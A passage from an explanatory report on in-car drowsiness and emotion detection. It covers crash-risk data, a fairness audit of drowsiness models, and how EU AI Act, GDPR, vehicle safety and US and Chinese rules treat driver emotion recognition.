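In the 1990s, researchers validated PERCLOS by keeping volunteers awake for long periods and comparing their eyelid closure with their lapses on a reaction-time test, meaning responses that came very late or not at all. The lapses provided a check that didn't depend on anyone's opinion of a face, and they are quite close to what makes a sleepy driver dangerous. Researchers have no equivalent test for anger.

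Drowsiness is also far more common than visible emotion. The table gives rough estimates from the Virginia Tech data. The last column is the share of crashes in which each factor appeared, multiplied by (*R* − 1) ÷ *R*, where *R* is the number by which the factor multiplies the risk. The first row uses the invented numbers from earlier.

| Factor | Share of ordinary driving | Risk multiplied by | Share of crashes | Crashes it could account for |
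|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible emotion (invented shares) | 0.2% | about 10 | 2% | 1.8% |
| Drowsiness, by PERCLOS | 6% | 2.8 | 10% | 6% |
| Distraction | 52% | about 2 | 68% | 34% |

These figures assume that each factor caused the extra crashes, and the comparison with model driving probably makes them all too high. The ranking is more reliable than the figures themselves. Distraction multiplies the risk far less than visible emotion does, but it accounts for many more crashes because drivers are distracted about half the time.

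Distraction is also partly visible, since a camera can detect that a driver has been looking at a phone for three seconds. The Virginia Tech data suggest that looking away matters much more than thinking about something else. Dingus found hands-free phone use in only 2 of the 905 crashes, and when the researchers removed tasks that involved glancing away or using the hands, the odds ratios were very close to 1. This complicates the explanation that emotion is dangerous because managing a feeling takes up mental effort needed for driving. If mental effort alone added much risk, one might expect absorbing conversations to add more than they did. However, it is very hard to tell from video what somebody is thinking about, and a furious argument may take more effort than an ordinary phone call.

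Drowsiness detection also fails, often because of the same things that make faces hard to read. The AAA Foundation's *Prevalence of Drowsy-Driving Crashes* describes an attempt to measure PERCLOS before the same 905 crashes. The researchers had to exclude 204 of them, mostly because glare, dark sunglasses or poor video hid the driver's eyes, or because the driver was not in the seat the whole time. A camera in a production car would lose sight of the driver's eyes for some of the same reasons.

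Drowsiness is also easy to miss without a camera, because the driver is usually wide awake by the time police arrive after a crash. *Prevalence of Drowsy Driving Crashes* (Owens, Dingus and colleagues, 2018) reports that official American statistics attribute only 1% to 2% of crashes to drowsiness, although Dingus's slides put the share of crashes involving heavy eyelid closure at about 10%.

The software can also work much better for some people than for others. In November 2026, ALFIE, a European project on ethical AI, published an audit of six drowsiness-detection models. The auditors tested each model on about 2,000 images of drivers, half of them drowsy, both with the full camera picture and with only the face. Five annotators had recorded each driver's apparent ethnicity and gender, and whether the driver wore glasses or had a beard.

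Every model did much better on some ethnic groups than on others, with a gap of 27 to 42 points between the highest and lowest scores on the F1 scale, where 100 is perfect. African and Middle Eastern drivers were most often among the lowest-scoring groups. The Middle Eastern group was one of the largest in the test, so a shortage of test images doesn't explain the result. One model missed 31% of drowsy women but only 15% of drowsy men, a difference that its overall accuracy didn't show.

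In 9 of the 12 tests, the models also detected drowsiness significantly better in men with beards. A beard can't make tiredness easier to see, so the models had probably learned something irrelevant from their training pictures. Comparing the models on fairness alone would be misleading, because the two that looked fairest were close to guessing at random and so worked about equally badly for everyone.

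The audit tested five publicly available models and one that the auditors had built themselves, so the products in cars may do better or worse. The models also classified single images, which can't distinguish a blink from the start of a microsleep, whereas PERCLOS measures eyelids over time. Some drowsiness warnings use steering rather than a camera. But if software can miss twice as many drowsy women as drowsy men when the main sign is closing eyes, a supplier has no reason to assume that its anger detector works equally well for both.

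Even with a perfect drowsiness alarm, a sleepy driver still has to stop and rest, and companies have little commercial interest in telling customers to drive less. Doerfler and Stark found that the three companies almost always proposed ways to keep people driving. In one patent, Cerence suggests telling jokes to a sleepy driver, which might keep them awake briefly but doesn't replace sleep.

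## What do laws and safety ratings require, allow or forbid?

The EU requires every new car to warn drowsy and distracted drivers, but it doesn't require any car to detect anger or sadness. It regulates emotion recognition through the AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence that came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The Act bans most uses of it at work and in education, and allows it elsewhere under conditions.

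### What counts as emotion recognition

Under the AI Act, an emotion recognition system is an AI system intended to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. *Recital 18*, an explanatory note to the Act reproduced by DATUREX, lists 11 examples of emotions, including happiness, anger, shame and amusement. The list omits fear but is not exhaustive. The recital excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, and so excludes systems that detect fatigue in professional drivers to prevent accidents.

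Detecting an obvious expression isn't emotion recognition either, unless the software uses it to infer an emotion. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), software that observes a smile is recognising emotion only if it concludes that the person is happy. Smart Eye's demonstration shows eight readings, of which Joy and Disgust would therefore meet the definition, but Brow Furrow and Mouth Open would not.

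Engagement is harder to classify. The guidelines treat inferring students' interest and attention as emotion recognition, but not tracking where they look during an exam. Bird & Bird's *What is an emotion recognition system under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* also concludes that gaze tracking and alertness monitoring should fall outside the definition. So an alarm that sounds when a driver looks away from the road is probably not emotion recognition, but a score for how engaged the driver feels might be. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such questions.

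The Commission interprets biometric data broadly, to include the face, voice, heartbeat, gait and typing style, so a carmaker can't avoid the rules by replacing the camera with a pulse sensor. According to heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*, draft guidelines from 2026 class smartwatch software that detects feelings from heart rate as high-risk. Written words are not biometric data, so a voice assistant would fall within the definition if it analysed the driver's tone but not if it analysed only a transcript.

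A system that predicts emotion only from speed, traffic and weather, like Bethge's phone app, would probably fall outside too, although it tries to predict the same feelings. McStay and Urquhart (2022) foresaw this gap in *In cars (are we really safest of all?)*. Some of the 13 experts they interviewed in 2020 described judging a driver's state from the car's movements and location. For example, a company might interpret heavy revving on a flat, quiet road as aggression. Steering is a borderline case. If typing style is biometric because it reflects how a particular person moves, the way someone turns a wheel might be as well.

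### The scientific objection in the law

The European Commission's *Recital 44* gives the official text of another explanatory note, in which EU legislators cite "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion recognition. The main shortcomings they list are limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. These correspond to three of the four criteria in the review by Barrett and colleagues, which the Commission's guidelines cite in a footnote. The recital omits the fourth, validity. Software could meet the other three just by predicting observers' labels well.

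Recitals explain a law but impose no duties. The scientific objection to emotion recognition applies as much in private cars as in offices, but legislators limited the ban to work and education because employers and schools have power over the people they monitor.

The final law is stricter than the Commission's first proposal. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* notes that the 2021 draft had no workplace ban. McStay and Urquhart explain that the draft mainly required companies to tell people when they were using the technology. In a joint opinion, the EU's two data protection bodies called inferring emotions "highly undesirable" and asked instead for a ban with narrow exceptions, such as for health and research. McStay and Urquhart thought safety systems in cars might qualify as another exception.

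The experts they interviewed disagreed too. Seth Grimes, an expert on emotional AI, called the idea of detecting angry or drowsy drivers to prevent crashes "dumb". An unnamed EU policymaker who had worked on data protection law saw risks, but thought measuring emotion might also do some social good. Karen Bennet, who had worked with North American carmakers, said she would love to see facial emotion recognition banned until it reached a certain level of accuracy. But she expected the technology to advance anyway, so she preferred standards for telling good systems from bad ones.

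### A private driver, a lorry driver and a taxi passenger

The ban does not cover a private driver who uses an emotion function in their own car. But the Act lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use, whether in a car or a shop, so the system's supplier will have to meet design and testing requirements. The Act exempts some listed systems, but according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, the Commission wants companies to interpret the exemptions narrowly.

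McStay and Urquhart describe the requirements in the 2021 proposal, most of which survived into the final law. Suppliers must manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight and document how they collected and labelled their training data. The data must also suit the people the system will be used on and the setting where it will operate. For example, a supplier that had trained its software on internet portraits would have to explain why those images were suitable for a system used on drivers at night.

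Suppliers must also declare how accurate their systems are, which would clearly improve on brochures that give no error rate. But the Act does not specify what an emotion recogniser's output must be compared with, so a supplier could report only how well it matches labels assigned by observers.

The Act also requires whoever deploys an emotion recognition system to inform the people exposed to it. This rule is less effective in a private car, because someone who uses an AI system for personal purposes is not a "deployer" under the Act, so a driver has no duty to tell a friend in the passenger seat. The carmaker might count as the deployer if it runs the assistant as an online service, but this is less clear if all the software runs inside the car. McStay and Urquhart note that people may not realise that a camera used to detect drowsiness is also being used to assess their mood. They suggest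 testing with drivers what is obvious.

The workplace ban applies to lorry drivers. The Commission's guidelines explicitly include cars among possible workplaces and cover self-employed people as well as employees. An employer can use a fatigue alarm, because fatigue is not an emotion, but can't score drivers for anger and discuss the results at their annual review. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

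The employer could try to rely on the exception for medical and safety reasons. The Commission reads "safety" as protecting life and health, so preventing theft or fraud would not qualify. It also rejects general monitoring of stress. But it accepts that an employer may measure stress or poor concentration where these pose a specific danger, for example to someone operating dangerous machinery, which arguably includes a 40-tonne lorry on a motorway.

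The monitoring must also be strictly necessary, which is harder to show. The guidelines tell employers to check for less intrusive alternatives, limit how long and whom they monitor, and use the data for nothing else. They also suggest getting a written expert opinion beforehand. The expert would have to explain why the employer needed to infer anger when the lorry could warn a driver who was speeding or tailgating. But the exception depends on the system's intended purpose, and employers don't first have to prove that the system prevents crashes.

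The ban might apply to a company car whose assistant detects a sales representative's irritation and changes its own tone of voice in response, even if the employer never sees the data. The car is a workplace, and making conversation more pleasant is not a safety reason. However, the guidelines allow call centres to use emotion recognition for staff training if the results don't reach human resources or affect the employment relationship. A carmaker could argue that its assistant is similar, but the guidelines don't discuss this case.

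A taxi passenger is a customer, so the ban doesn't protect them. The guidelines allow a call centre to track callers' anger, and advertisers to use emotion recognition to personalise messages, as long as they don't break the separate bans on harmful manipulation and exploitation. A taxi company could do something similar, but as the deployer, it would have to tell the passenger. Gawain Morrison, the founder of the emotion-sensing company Sensum, expected cabin sensing to lead to selling things to passengers during the ride. He imagined that people who opted out might pay 10% more.

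A taxi driver works in the same cabin as the passengers. Under the guidelines, a system aimed at the public may sometimes capture staff, but the operator must take precautions against this and make sure staff don't suffer for it. A taxi company would probably have to point the camera at the back seat or remove the driver's face from the image.

### Why a music feature could face more rules than a safety feature

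An AI system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already regulates. AI safety components in vehicles are partly exempt from the high-risk duties because vehicles already go through type approval, and legislators didn't want to add a second set of checks. In type approval, an authority checks a model before the manufacturer can sell it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, keeps this exemption in a revised form. The main high-risk duties don't apply directly to these components, but the Commission must take those duties into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

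Whether an emotion recogniser is a safety component depends partly on its purpose. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The provider's instructions, technical documents and promotional materials all count as evidence of this intent. Doerfler and Stark found suppliers advertising emotion recognition as a way to prevent crashes, and these claims may lead to their products being classified as safety components.

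A system sold for comfort can still be a safety component if its failure would endanger someone. The draft EU guidelines count false positives as failures, but not mere inconvenience. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) gives lane assistance as an example of a system whose failure creates a safety hazard. Playing an unwanted calming song wouldn't create such a hazard, but braking sharply on a motorway because the system mistook a squint for anger probably would.

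Software that reads a driver's face to choose music is not a safety component, so it gets no exemption and must meet all the duties for listed high-risk systems. Software that reads the same face to decide when the car should slow down might qualify for the exemption, although its mistakes could be far more dangerous.

It is unclear whether that would work, because the second system is also on the high-risk list as an emotion recogniser. The Omnibus specifies which assessment to use when a listed system is part of certain other regulated products, such as lifts and toys, but not when it is part of a vehicle. Read literally, the exemption would also remove the duty to inform people and even the workplace ban, which legislators probably didn't intend. A cautious carmaker would follow the rules for listed systems.

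The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. The table shows when the main rules start to apply.

| Date | Rule |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on emotion recognition at work and in education |
| 7 July 2026 | Distraction warnings on every new car (a separate vehicle law) |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to inform people exposed to emotion recognition |
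| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, including emotion recognition |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that it kept the existing bans and the August date for most transparency duties. The 2028 date has limited relevance to cars. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* links it to a section of the Act's product list that doesn't include vehicles.

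A supplier that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can also keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. An emotion recogniser launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years. But carmakers often update their software, and a major update would make the new duties apply.

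The draft guidelines may also change. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) reports that the Commission published them on 19 May and invited comments until 23 June, before the Omnibus became law.

### The warnings every new car must have

The EU's General Safety Regulation, a 2019 vehicle law, requires warnings for drowsiness and distraction. The distraction system uses a camera to track the driver's head and eyes. Carscoops' *Every New Car In Europe Now Spies On Your Face* explains that the system must respond if the driver looks towards the lower part of the cabin, such as the central screen, for more than 3.5 seconds at speeds above 50 km/h. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is 6 seconds. The car then gives a visible warning and a sound.

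An inspector can check these rules with a stopwatch and a recording of the driver's eyes. Regulators could not write an equivalent rule for anger, such as one requiring a warning after ten seconds, because they have no agreed way to tell when the anger began.

The regulation also limits what carmakers can do with the data. The systems must work in a closed loop, which means they can't continuously record or keep data beyond what they need for the warning. They must delete the data immediately after processing, and third parties can never access it. According to one recital, the systems should also work without any biometric information, including facial recognition. McStay and Urquhart take this to mean that the data shouldn't identify the driver, since a camera has to measure the face and eyes in some way to detect distraction.

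The safety law requires the camera to check for distraction. A carmaker that also wants to use the camera to infer emotions for a different purpose, such as choosing a playlist, can't rely on that law and would need a separate legal basis under data protection law.

The closed-loop rule may also be hard to enforce. Carscoops, citing the Belgian broadcaster VRT, reports that Volvo admitted processing driver-monitoring data on external cloud servers. Privacy campaigners complain that no independent body checks whether carmakers follow the rule.

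Safety ratings give carmakers another reason to install monitoring. Euro NCAP, which awards cars up to five stars for safety, has included driver monitoring in its ratings for several years. According to a roadmap that McStay and Urquhart cite, it aims to reduce distraction and impairment from causes such as alcohol and fatigue. The 2026 protocols give more weight to monitoring but don't appear to reward detecting emotion, so a carmaker can aim for five stars without it.

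### The United States and China

In a 2021 infrastructure law, the US Congress ordered the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, to require new cars to have technology that detects impaired drivers and prevents or limits their driving. The technology can monitor how the person drives, measure their blood alcohol, or do both. The law is aimed mainly at drunk driving and doesn't mention emotion.

NHTSA missed the November 2024 deadline for the final rule, having published only an early request for comments that January. Carscoops expects driver monitoring to become compulsory by 2027, but that date fits the original timetable. Carmakers are supposed to get two to three years to comply after the final rule, so any delay to the rule also delays the date by which new cars must comply.

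A mistake under the American rule would also be more serious than a false distraction warning in Europe, which is just an annoying beep. A car that wrongly classified its driver as impaired might not start. If a future version treated visible anger as impairment, a driver could be stranded because the system misclassified a squint as anger.

China has regulated data collected in cars under trial provisions since October 2021. Companies may collect biometric features such as faces, voiceprints and heart rhythm only to make driving safer, and only when this is sufficiently necessary. The provisions also encourage companies to process data inside the car and to leave collection off until the driver turns it on. An assistant that scanned faces just to choose jokes would be hard to justify under the safety condition. A company might argue that it isn't collecting biometric features because it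 measures expressions without identifying anyone.

### Is an inferred emotion sensitive data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person. If a car stores an anger score in a driver's profile, the score is personal data, even if the driver was calm. In the 2017 Nowak case, the Court of Justice ruled that opinions and assessments can be personal data, including an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers.

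The GDPR gives some kinds of data extra protection, and companies generally need explicit consent or another special justification to use them. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) quote the full list, which includes health, religion, sexual orientation and biometric data used to identify someone, but not emotions. Ann Cavoukian, a privacy expert and psychologist whom McStay and Urquhart interviewed, thinks emotions deserve the same protection as health information. An inference that a driver is depressed would probably count as health data already, but an inference that they are annoyed by a traffic jam probably wouldn't.

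The two laws also define biometric data differently. Under the AI Act, measurements of a driver's face can be biometric data even if they don't reveal who the driver is. The GDPR counts them only if they allow or confirm the driver's identification. Emotion readings could be more accurate if a car learned each driver's usual expressions, but the car would have to identify the driver to load the right profile. If it uses the face to do that, it processes sensitive data, and stricter privacy rules may apply.

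European data protection authorities have said that a seller can't make consent to data processing part of the contract to buy or lease a car. The buyer can't consent for someone who borrows the car, or for the next owner.

### Can a driver correct a wrong inference?

The GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. An anger score is much harder to prove wrong than a misspelt name. If a driver says they weren't angry, the company could answer that its software did output a score of 0.9 and that its record of that output is accurate.

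In Nowak, the court said that accuracy depends on the purpose for which an organisation collected the data. An exam candidate can't use the right to have data corrected to change wrong answers afterwards, because the answers are supposed to show what the candidate knew at the time. By the same reasoning, an engineer who keeps anger scores to study how the software behaves may have accurate records even when the scores are wrong about the driver, but an insurer that treats the scores as evidence of the driver's temper needs them to be right. A court might not extend the ruling this way.

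Companies often answer privacy concerns by saying that the car does not store what it senses. Deleting data quickly reduces the risk of misuse, but it also leaves the driver with nothing to correct. An inference can also have effects after the data is deleted. McStay and Urquhart give the example of a car that detects fatigue, suggests upbeat music and deletes the measurements, while the music recommendation stays on record. If a log showed that the car told its driver to calm down at 5.42 p.m., someone reading it could infer that the driver was angry, even after the car had deleted the image of the squint that prompted the message.

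Such a log could matter after a crash. Gary Burnett, an expert on human factors in driving, raised the possibility of courts using cabin data in road-rage cases. Duncan Minty, an insurance ethics consultant, distinguished between insurers using emotional data to set prices and using it to decide claims. Rough accuracy may be good enough for pricing a large group, because many of the errors cancel out, but rejecting one person's claim requires much better evidence. If software alone makes a decision with such serious effects, the GDPR gives people some protection, including the right to have a person review it. But the reviewer would still have to judge from a score, and perhaps a few seconds of video, whether the driver had been angry.
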